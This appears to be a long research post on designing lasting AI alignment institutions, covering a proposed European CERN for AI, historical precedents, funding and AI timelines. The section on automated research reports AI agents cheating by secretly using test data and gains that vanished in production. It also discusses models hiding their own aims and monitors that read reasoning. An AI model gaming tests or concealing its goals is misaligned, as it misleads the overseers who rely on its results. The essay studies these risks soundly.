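Programmes would have one of two security levels. Most lower-security work would take place at universities and companies across Europe, so many members would host some of the research. Programmes with dangerous results, such as those on cyberattacks, would nearly always keep their staff together at a secure site. The institution would publish its early models for anyone to use. As its models became more dangerous, it would license them to approved companies, and it would run the most dangerous ones itself so that customers never received a copy.

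Member governments would have ultimate control through a board with one representative from each country, and perhaps a European Commission representative to break ties. The board would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions about building and releasing models, but stay out of daily management. Two expert boards would advise it. The Mission Alignment Board would audit strategy, publish some of its findings and plan how the institution's governance should change as AI improves. Its members would nominate their own successors, as the trustees of Anthropic's trust do, but governments would have to approve them. The Scaling and Deployment Board would deal with safety and model releases.

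Companies could advise and contribute money but would have no vote. They might get partial rights to a programme's inventions in return for funding it. They could also license models or rent spare computing power.

The founding members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Partial members would pay less and take part only in lower-security work. The board could suspend a member's vote or expel it for a serious breach, such as passing on technology without permission.

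| Feature | CERN | The Centre's plan | Copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final authority | Member governments | Member governments | Yes |
| Levels of membership | Full members, associates and observers | Full and partial members | Largely |
| Purpose | Particle physics | AI research, economic growth and security | No |
| Votes | One per state | Partly weighted by investment | No |
| Choice of research | Members agree on a main machine | Directors run many separate programmes | No |
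| Results | Generally available | More restricted as the danger grows | Partly |
| Legal basis | Treaty | EU regulation | No |

The plan resembles CERN mainly in who controls it, and its finances would be very different. The Centre estimates that the institution would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Per year, that is roughly eight or nine times what CERN's members pay. AI chips last about four years on average, whereas the Large Hadron Collider should run for more than thirty. If half of the €25 billion went on chips, replacing them would cost about €3 billion a year, more than twice CERN's annual budget.

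Petropoulos and colleagues know that the initial funding would run out, and want members to make long commitments. They cite a rule that CERN's members must stay for at least seven years. But the seven years were counted from 1954, when CERN's Convention came into force, so a government can now leave with one to two years' notice.

### A regulation instead of a treaty

Critics argue that European AI initiatives lack the treaty basis and independence that have kept CERN stable. The Centre decided against a treaty because it thought negotiations would take too long. It prefers a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private research body that the EU creates by regulation. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking behind the shared supercomputers, began operating ten months after it was proposed.

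A body that governments can create quickly is also easier to change. EU ministers could normally amend its founding regulation with the votes of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the population, whereas at CERN one government can block a change of purpose. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would have no vote on the amendment, even if they had helped found and fund the institution.

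The legal form also doesn't guarantee much independence in practice. The EU's auditors found that EuroHPC recruited only 21 additional staff in 2023, for a total of 36. Petropoulos and colleagues blame restrictive hiring rules that EuroHPC adopted voluntarily and a governance structure that left responsibilities unclear. They want the new institution to set its own salaries. That would help, but only as long as its board resisted pressure to bring them back into line with those at other EU bodies.

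The Centre can reasonably reply that a treaty as narrow as CERN's would suit AI badly, but CERN's history suggests a compromise. European governments set up a provisional council in 1952, which planned the laboratory while they negotiated and ratified the permanent treaty. An AI institution could likewise start under EU law and later move to a treaty that protects its funding and independence but leaves its research programme open.

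### Who would join?

Miles Brundage, the former head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, says a more basic problem is that the idea lacks a plan that suits the countries and companies it needs. AI companies have products, trade secrets and investors to protect, and their governments may see the companies as a military advantage, whereas CERN's founding governments had no profitable collider businesses.

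A simple example shows who would hold out. Suppose four developers are racing for a prize worth 100. The leader has a 50 per cent chance of winning and each of the others has one chance in six. There is also a chance r that the race ends in disaster and nobody gets anything, whereas a joint project would safely produce the same prize. If the four shared it equally, the leader would join only if

25 > 50 × (1 − r), or r > 50 per cent

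The others would join even if r were zero, because 25 is more than their expected 16.7. If the split were instead 45 for the leader and about 18.3 for each of the others, the leader would join as long as r were above 10 per cent, and the others would still gain. A joint project therefore needs to offer the leader a larger share, but the developers would find it hard to agree on the size of that share because each is likely to overestimate its own chances of winning. The leader would accept less if it thought a disaster would be worse than losing the race.

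The Centre's weighted votes and rules for sharing benefits partly address this. Several countries could host data centres, and companies would get licences and some ownership of inventions. These terms might well be enough for Europe, which has few leading AI companies and so less to give up, but they seem unlikely to persuade a leading American or Chinese developer to stop building its own models. Brundage's objection is therefore strongest against the single joint project.

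### Inspectors before researchers

A laboratory cannot make companies use the safety methods it develops. Some critics therefore conclude that safety needs enforcement more than research, and that governments should first set up an inspection agency. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries have not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

Supporters of a laboratory can reply that nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but alignment researchers have no equivalent measurement. Without better methods, an inspection agency might approve a dangerous model because it passed the available tests. AI inspectors would also need governments to act on their findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a response.

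The critics are still probably right that inspection should come first. Inspectors could start by counting chips, checking how companies use them and examining security against theft, none of which requires solving alignment. Research could then extend what they can check. The Centre's hardware programme, for example, includes tamper-resistant features to help verify how people use AI chips.

It would be unwise for one institution to both train frontier models and carry out inspections, because it would have to inspect itself. The Centre's plan has a smaller version of this problem. The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write the safety rules, share daily responsibility for following them, and audit whether the institution had done so. Moving the audits to an outside agency would be an easy improvement.

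### Another competitor

A shared laboratory might also speed up progress in AI capabilities. The institution the Centre proposes would train large models, publish the early ones and perhaps eventually work at the frontier. Even its research on reliability could make AI systems more useful, and so encourage companies to build stronger ones sooner. If the existing companies carried on as before, Europe would have added another competitor in AI development.

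The Centre would respond to the danger with secure sites, restrictions on releasing models and rules that tighten as capabilities grow. Its supporters can also argue that about €10 billion a year is too little to advance frontier AI much, given that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. But an institution too small to speed up the race would also struggle to compete in it, and the economic case for the plan depends on Europe becoming competitive. A safety laboratory that studied other developers' models would largely avoid this dilemma, but it would probably lose some of the political support that comes from promising growth.

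### What governments have agreed

The EU has put most of its effort into computing power. In July 2026 it invited bids for centres much larger than the AI factories. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) describes the new centres as sites for training next-generation AI. EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) puts the call at €30 billion for up to seven sites, an average of more than €4 billion each. The limit for one AI factory was €400 million when the Centre published its plan.

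The total is close to what the Centre wanted for its whole institution. It would buy shared computing power, but not the central laboratory, research directors or reserved quarter for foundational work. So far there is only an invitation to bid, and a working data centre is some way off. In November the EU went on to plan €50 billion of investment in AI and quantum computing, according to CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026), but researchers cannot yet spend that money.

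Europe has also asked companies and foundations for in-kind contributions of models, computing time, data or training. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and others made the first pledges in October to an initiative called RAISE. RAISE aims to help scientists use AI in their work, so alignment researchers would benefit only incidentally.

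On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the closest thing to a European CERN for AI. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office, describes an open, non-profit laboratory for work "too long-term for private venture capital alone". The laboratory will start with more than €1 billion, about a thirtieth of what the Centre proposed.

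Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million of this over five years. CERN gets most of its money from governments, whereas the new laboratory gets most of its money from private partners. Five years is a reasonable start, but it is only as long as one of the Centre's shorter research programmes, and the laboratory will need new commitments before it can plan much further ahead.

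The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years. This equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, roughly a ninth of the number needed to train a frontier model in 2025. The laboratory could do a lot of useful research with these chips, but it could not match the leading companies by copying their methods.

The initiative has chosen the legal form of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium. *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)* (2025), an entry in the OECD's guide to AI policies, describes this form as a way for EU countries to set up joint projects faster. The Commission has promised to speed up the consortium's approval. The laboratory is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

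The EU frontier AI lab initiative is closer in purpose to von der Leyen's European competitor than to a safety laboratory. Its founders want to keep talented researchers in Europe, reduce dependence on foreign technology and help start new companies. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* also lists AI for the physical world and world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change) among the early priorities. All of these are mainly ways to make AI more capable.

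Governments have paid for alignment research more directly through smaller arrangements, such as Britain's Alignment Project and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Neither has a treaty or permanent budget like CERN's, but both were set up to make AI safe.

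## What the cases have in common and where they differ

CERN has kept its original purpose longer than any other institution in this table, and only the Human Genome Project finished what it set out to do.

| Case | Who pays, and how fast they can stop | Who can change the purpose | Who chooses the research | How people judge progress | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 25 states, each with one to two years' notice | All members together | The Council, on physicists' advice | Discoveries and working machines | By agreement, or with fewer than five members |
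| Human Genome Project | Two US agencies, a charity and other governments; 90 days' notice between the agencies | The funders | The funders, through shared plans | Bases, cost and accuracy | Finished in 2003 |
| US fusion programme | Congress, every year | Congress | DOE, on scientists' advice | Q, and the distance to a power station | No end date |
| Bell Labs, to 1984 | Telephone customers, through AT&T, with no easy exit | AT&T and the courts | Its managers and researchers | Use to the telephone network | No end date |
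| NIH grants | Congress, every year | Congress | Scientists, through peer review | Papers and reviewers' opinions | Each grant expires |
| Company alignment teams | One company, often every quarter | Executives | Executives and team leaders | Use to the company's models | Executives disband them |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Mainly one foundation, though Oxford could block spending | Its director and Oxford | Individual researchers | No agreed measure | Oxford closed it in 2024 |
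| MIRI | Private donors, at will | Its leaders | Its leaders | The leaders' own judgement | No end date |
| Alignment Project | Sixteen backers, round by round | The British government | A government team | No agreed measure | Grants expire |
| Resolution | One foundation, with about two years' money at full size | Its leaders | Its research directors | Theorems and experiments | No end date |

Ten cases, several of them famous, cannot show which of these features keep an institution alive. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 intergovernmental bodies founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent office and a regular budget. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had died, at an average age of 23. The findings apply better to CERN, which is intergovernmental, than to MIRI, but the sample includes the failures that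 histories of great laboratories leave out.

### Payers and notice

In this sample, bodies with more members lived longer. Each extra member state was associated with about a 3 per cent lower risk of death, and ten extra members with a 27 per cent lower risk. Causation may partly run the other way, because failing bodies lose members and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted members at the end of each body's life. Her figures for World War I avoid this problem by counting members in 1914. The 31 bodies that survived the war and its aftermath had an average of 14 members that year, while the 16 that died had seven. Many of those that died were European, though, so the smaller bodies may have died because they were closer to the fighting.

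*What Kills International Organisations*, a later article by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, identifies outside shocks as a leading immediate cause of death and finds that new organisations with few members are more likely to succumb. Most alignment institutes are new and have few funders.

An institution usually survives the loss of one funder. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* examined departures between 1815 and 2014 and found that one member leaving generally did not affect an organization's survival, but that the risk rose with the share of members leaving. CERN got through Spain's departure without much difficulty, but nobody knows what would happen to it if Germany and Britain left together.

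Bell Labs did well for almost sixty years without many funders. It could depend on AT&T because AT&T's telephone customers had nowhere else to go. The Human Genome Project's American agencies could have ended their partnership on 90 days' notice but never did. The Alignment Project had sixteen backers but relied on one small team. Having funders that can't leave quickly seems to protect an institution more than having many funders. Neither helps much if everything depends on a few people or on one host, as it did at FHI.

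Having more sources of income can also have drawbacks. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health* draws on ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager's review of decades of research on charities with several sources of income. More sources sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and sometimes made no difference. Each source takes staff time for applications and reports. People may also give less to a charity they think is already well funded, which could become a problem for Resolution now that it has announced a $160 million grant.

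### Purpose and the choice of research

CERN's history supports a narrow written purpose, whereas Bell Labs did well while interpreting its purpose broadly. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that bodies with broad remits survive better because they can move into other activities, but her main statistical model shows no clear disadvantage for narrow ones. Technical and scientific bodies ceased to exist at about 60 per cent of the rate of economic ones. The long-term survivors include the Universal Postal Union and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which do narrow jobs that somebody will always need.

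When technical bodies did close, a successor often took over their work. A secretariat founded in 1902 to standardise drug names faded away during World War I, and the World Health Organization eventually took on the job. Alignment research could continue in the same way after its institutes close, as FHI's research topics did.

The evidence on who should choose the research is less consistent. Researchers at Bell Labs and Howard Hughes investigators did well with a lot of freedom. The genome project's managers set targets for their centres and phased out the weak ones. This also worked, because the managers knew what they wanted and could check whether they had it. FHI gave its researchers at least as much freedom as Bell Labs did, but it struggled to reorganise as it grew. One difference is that Bell Labs' researchers worked near thousands of engineers who had practical problems to solve.

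### Measures and methods

The genome project's managers had clear figures for cost and speed, so they could see by 1993 that their laboratories would be too slow. Fusion researchers had an equally clear measure in Q and made great progress, but Congress still cut their budget. A good measure evidently helps people steer a programme more than it helps them keep it funded. Bell Labs had no such number for its research, but its researchers could eventually learn from the telephone network whether an invention was useful.

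The genome project switched to new sequencing machines near the end without changing its goal, and early American fusion managers were right not to bet on one design. But flexibility isn't enough by itself. MIRI changed its research methods in 2013 and again in 2017, and its leaders still judged the later programme a failure.

The people an institute hires affect how well it can change. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) found that teams with a higher share of generalists produce more innovative research, even after controlling for the team's range of knowledge. But the scientists best able to keep innovating throughout their careers publish fewer papers and are becoming rarer. An institute that hires by paper count would probably miss many of the people it would need after a capability shift.

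### Rules for ending

Planned endings are rare. Only four of the 218 deaths in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's sample happened because a founding treaty expired. One was the European Coal and Steel Community, which ended in 2002. CERN's Convention lets the members dissolve the laboratory by agreement at any time and share any surplus in proportion to what each has paid, but it has no test for deciding whether the laboratory's work is done.

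The genome project shows the advantages of an end date, but setting one does not guarantee that an institution will last until then. OpenAI's Superalignment team was meant to last four years and ended after about ten months.

*Organizational Lifespan as Commitment* (Jaag, 2026) models mathematically when a founder should promise permanence, set an end date, or let a later board decide. The paper is about charitable foundations, but its reasoning also fits a research institute. If the same well-intentioned people make all the decisions, leaving the choice open is never worse than a fixed rule, because they can always choose to continue.

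Permanence can help when the institute relies on early staff to build skills and relationships that lose their value if it closes. Suppose their effort e is worth ηe to the institute while it stays open, costs them ce²/2, and brings them a share α of its value. Let p be the chance that conditions stay good. If a later board would close the institute in bad conditions, the staff choose

effort with a permanent charter = αη/c
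effort with an open choice = pαη/c

Take η = 10, c = 1, α = ½ and p = 0.8, and suppose that running the institute in bad conditions loses 60 before counting the value of the staff's effort. Staff put in 5 units of effort under a permanent charter and 4 under an open one. Leaving out the institute's direct value in good conditions, which is the same either way, the totals are

permanent: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (50 − 60) − 12.5 = 25.5
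open choice: 0.8 × 40 − 8 = 24

The permanent charter does slightly better, even though the institute would be worth closing in bad conditions. With these numbers, the advantage disappears if p falls to 0.6. Because AI changes so quickly, an alignment institute may well face odds like that over a decade, so the case for permanence is weaker than for a particle physics laboratory.

An end date is useful if a later board would otherwise keep the institute open for its own jobs and prestige. Jaag also distinguishes how long a funder exists from how long its grants last. A foundation that plans to close in ten years can still sign a contract covering all the time a researcher needs, and that researcher would then be no more secure if the foundation were permanent.

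### Where the features conflict

FHI's loose remit let a topic that began as a book chapter become its most important subject, while MIRI's broad goal let it leave alignment research almost entirely. A donor who wants to prevent changes like MIRI's will probably also prevent some like FHI's. A charter could commit the institution to a problem and leave the methods open, which is roughly how CERN keeps its purpose while replacing its machines. Somebody would still have to decide whether a new project addressed the problem, and alignment researchers often disagree about that.

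Funding from many payers is stable but slow to arrange. CERN's founders took from February 1952 to September 1954 to turn a provisional agreement into a treaty in force, whereas Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a grant that a single funder made in six weeks. At the current rate estimated by METR, the length of task that AI models can complete would double almost nine times in the time CERN's founders took.

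Researchers who leave a company are freer to speak, but may lose access to its models. A former OpenAI researcher told the publication Transformer that the company had a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. The loss of access may be small, since some company employees reported having little more access than academics do.

Secure funding protects failing work as well as slow work. An early review of the Howard Hughes investigators could not have distinguished slow successes from failures. Cutting funding does not solve this problem. When fusion budgets fell in the 1980s, American managers protected the tokamak and cut work on alternative designs.

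### How alignment differs from the older sciences

EIROforum, a partnership of large European research organisations that includes CERN, has published criteria for research facilities that last. According to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), they include relevance to a scientific community, sustainable governance, guaranteed funding for running costs and the ability to attract talent. An alignment institute could copy much of its governance and finance from older institutions, but staying relevant and keeping its staff would be harder.

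Alignment researchers have no equivalent of a finished genome. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, a post on an online forum, argues that the field lacks shared infrastructure, an agreed goal and an underlying basic science. With enough money, people could perhaps build the infrastructure, but an agreed goal is more difficult. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely put a very capable AI system in a position to do serious harm and watch how it behaves. Researchers therefore have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the system they care about.

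Older sciences have survived many bad judgements by correcting them later. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed carried light. Physicists could be wrong about it for decades without doing serious harm. But a company that mistakenly believes a powerful AI system is safe could release it, and the system might cause harm before anyone corrects the mistake.

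The object of study also changes much faster in alignment research. *Science at Risk* (2025) describes a French programme that gives recurring support to ecological studies lasting from 10 to 102 years. A century of records on one bird population becomes more valuable with each added year because the species is still there. Ten years of measurements on a discontinued language model would mostly be of historical interest. Alignment institutes should therefore try hardest to preserve general methods, experienced people and their reputation for honesty.

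Physicists share the machines at CERN, whereas AI companies own the leading models and compete for the people who study them. Transformer puts the average stipend of an American doctoral student in computer science at roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Even Resolution, which pays high salaries, will not match the equity that AI companies offer. If such an institute lost a fifth of its remaining original staff each year, about half would be left after three years.

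Some alignment research also makes AI more capable or easier to sell. Training on human feedback, now standard for language models, is an example. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* observes that companies' efforts to understand their systems are often tied to making them more powerful. CERN can generally publish its results because a better measurement of the Higgs boson does not help anyone build a dangerous product. An alignment institute would need to decide case by case whether to publish.

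### When AI does the research

The largest difference may be that AI systems can now do part of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and used the scores to plan its next attempt. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

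The agents' best methods improved results on all ten problems, including on tests the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers compared these methods with ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the humans. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help.

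The comparison favours the agents because they could retry and the humans could not. Chen and colleagues also chose problems with established tests. They found cheating, including attempts to use test data secretly, in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

An earlier Anthropic experiment shows the risk of relying on test scores. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two researchers spent seven days on the problem of a weak teacher training a stronger student, and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's full ability. Nine AI agents then closed 97 per cent in five more days, but the gain disappeared in production.

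Bowkis and colleagues worry most about research for which no good test exists. Developers train AI agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents built on the same model may also share mistakes. Suppose ten papers each make it twice as likely that a new model is safe as that it is secretly pursuing its own aims. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would reduce the chance of hidden aims to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and are worthless if it is. The chance is then about

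0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

That is roughly fifty times higher, even though nobody made an error in any single paper.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about experimental work, much of which looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The two positions are compatible, and together they suggest how an institute should divide its work. Agents can search for methods where tests are reliable, while people choose the tests, look for shared assumptions and decide what the results mean. Bowkis and colleagues expect human researchers to eventually work rather like a funding body that evaluates grant results. An institute would then need fewer people to run experiments, a larger budget for compute, and enough experienced researchers to challenge the agents' conclusions.

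### A worked design

Imagine an alignment institute with 80 staff and a budget of $60 million a year. Its rules, mostly borrowed from the older cases, might look like this:

| Feature | Rule | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Payers | Three governments, two foundations and a pool of AI companies, each paying $10 million a year, with two years' notice | CERN |
| Charter | Study how to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably do what developers and users intend; no fixed methods | CERN, with looser wording |
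| Changing the charter | Five of the six payers must agree, after six months' public notice | CERN and MIRI |
| Staff | Five-year appointments, with two more years' pay for people it drops | Howard Hughes |
| Research | Directors choose projects of up to two years and keep a fifth of the budget uncommitted | Bell Labs and Resolution |
| Review | A check against new models every six months, and an outside panel every three years | Human Genome Project |
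| Model access | Contracts with at least two companies, which may delay publication for security but not forbid it | UK AI Security Institute |
| Lean years | A $60 million reserve and a costed plan to run on $36 million a year | Fusion research and NIH |
| End | Closes after ten years unless outsiders with no job at stake vote to renew it | Human Genome Project |

Governments could break their promise to give notice, as NIH did to many researchers when it cancelled grants in 2025. The foundations and companies would therefore place their two years' payments with an independent trustee at the start, and donors would provide the reserve. This would tie up $120 million, or two years of spending, before the institute hires anyone, which is a serious drawback if the next few years matter most.

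Every six months, the institute would review which projects would still make sense if models could complete tasks three times as long, the increase METR's trend implies by the next review. The outside panel would include people who doubted the institute's main ideas. Staff would use agents from one developer to check work by agents from another, which should reduce shared mistakes, though models trained on similar data may still make the same ones.

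### Testing the design

If AI shares crashed and both foundations and the companies gave notice, the institute would have its full $60 million for two more years, then $30 million a year from the governments. If it cut its spending to $36 million a year, it would need $6 million a year from the reserve, which would last ten years, ignoring interest and inflation. Keeping staff would also be easier, because AI companies would be hiring less.

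A general recession would be much worse. If two of the governments also left, income would fall to $10 million, and the reserve would cover the $26 million annual gap for only 2.3 years. With the notice period, the institute would last a little over four years, whereas American fusion researchers waited twenty-nine years for the government to return to an energy programme.

In the hypothetical capability shift, half the institute's work concerns monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and the leading companies then switch to models that write hardly any. The directors have $12 million uncommitted, and half of their other $48 million becomes available each year as projects end. They could therefore redirect $36 million within a year without breaking a contract or changing the charter, more than enough to replace the $30 million of obsolete work. But if METR's trend held, the tasks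 that models can complete would become about ten times longer in that year, so the new projects would already need revision.

Money and a flexible charter cannot guarantee access to the new models. Companies might call the design a trade secret and refuse to renew their contracts with the institute. The staff could fall back on openly available models, as Chen and colleagues did, but those might still use the old design. The institute would then keep publishing good papers about a kind of AI that the leading companies no longer built. Its outside panel might not notice for some time, because it has no agreed measure of progress.

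The design is weakest if both shocks come at once, perhaps after a serious accident with a new kind of model. Share prices would fall, and worried donors might leave just as company lawyers restricted access to the model that caused the accident. The institute would have at least two years' money and many people asking for its advice, but it might be unable to examine the model they were asking about. Governments could require the company to give the institute access, so the founders should try to get that power written into law before they need it.

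## Planning for decades when powerful AI may be years away

Building an institute to last takes time and money that could go to research now. If AI that can do most research arrives within a few years, much of this effort will probably be wasted, because by then companies and governments may have made the decisions that matter, or AI systems may be doing the alignment research themselves. People who make this objection can still want more alignment research, but they want funders to pay for it now.

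The strength of the objection depends on timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI will be able to do most of the work people do, including research.

### What forecasters expect

Many people shortened their timelines for powerful AI in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

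The evidence has large gaps. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times if the team includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Forecasters disagree about what follows. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the change was slightly too large. Two forecasts from before the assessment give later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used a deliberately simple model, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters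 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events).

| Forecaster, 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
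| Mowshowitz, November | AI can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| METR, February | AI automates 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May | Most of the panel agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May | The same | Median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 |

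The panel's dates are late partly because its milestone is demanding. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates also assume that the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 per cent likely. Combining the medians gives a rough estimate of a 40 per cent chance of this happening by 2050. AI would affect an alignment institute much earlier, when it could do most AI research but not yet every office job.

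The experts' recent record also suggests that their dates are too late. They expected the longest task that a model could complete with 80 per cent reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it, experts had done so by somewhat less, and AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

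However, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that AI will transform everything that year. Tadepalli points out that faster AI research at Anthropic is not evidence that AI will soon master everything else, and he suspects that extra compute for experiments explains much of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. But when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of an older model, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or 40 per cent of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

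### Reasons to plan for longer

The first reply to the objection is that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved one member's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR found that changing one assumption in the group's model could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

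More agreement among experts would remove only part of this uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback when nothing decisive happens that year.

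Uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive doesn't justify dividing money equally between preparing for early and late arrival. Research funded now may still be useful if AI arrives late, whereas unspent money won't help if it arrives early.

Another reply is that training people and building trust take years, however soon powerful AI arrives. Ord (2014) argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that some work is worth more if done early, including choosing a direction, helping a field grow, and starting research that has to be done in sequence. Work on a specific danger is often better done later, when people can see the danger clearly.

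This is sound advice if there is time to follow it. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032, which is too late on the shortest timelines. Short training programmes, hiring from other fields and 18-month research aims like Anthropic's make more sense on those timelines.

AI might also replace many of the new researchers, though perhaps not those whose work is hardest to check. METR's evidence of acceleration comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so AI could speed up model development long before it can take over alignment theory. In that case, experienced people would be scarcer and more valuable when timelines were shortest.

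Trust is also useful on short timelines. METR was able to examine Anthropic in 2026, presumably because it already had a reputation for careful work. Their agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. A new institute would have had trouble getting the same access in a few weeks. But METR is only a few years old, so building enough trust to be useful evidently doesn't take decades.

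### Is alignment ever finished?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is a mistake to plan around a single moment when AI safety succeeds or fails. He expects powerful AI to spread to many developers and users, some of them malicious or reckless. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which reliably generates electricity or destroys cities when its operators want it to, but people still live with the danger of nuclear war. On this view, institutions will have to keep working on safety for as long as people use AI.

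If Casper is right, planning for decades makes sense regardless of the forecasts. But his argument supports safety institutions in general better than it supports an alignment institute. He thinks the field already pays too much attention to technical alignment, and he would put government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters first.

Other researchers reply that institutions can enforce only safety methods that somebody has invented. Governments could not require high-containment equipment in virus laboratories until engineers had built it. This seems right, and it allows for both kinds of institution.

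A different objection is that AI far more capable than people would transform research institutions, so today's arrangements would matter for a few decades at most. Even then, an institute could last twenty or thirty years. Alignment work may also have to be redone for each new kind of model, as the shift to language models showed. But if AI systems could reliably align their successors, people might have little of this work left to do.

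### A pause would change the dates

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible. The project's members don't want development to go that fast. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If governments or companies acted on this, researchers might have many more years, and institutions that already existed would be best placed to use them.

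So far nobody has agreed to such a pause, and one might not last long if agreed. Bostrom (2026), the founder of FHI, modelled the timing of superintelligence from the point of view of people who already exist. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

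A short pause is a reason to have staff ready rather than fifty years of funding. If the pause lasted one year and a new institute needed six months to recruit, the institute would miss half the pause.

### Patient philanthropy

Donors to other causes also must choose whether to give now or later. The economist Philip Trammell proposed patient philanthropy, the idea that donors may do more good by investing their money and giving it away much later. At 5 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $17 million in 200 years (80,000 Hours, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*).

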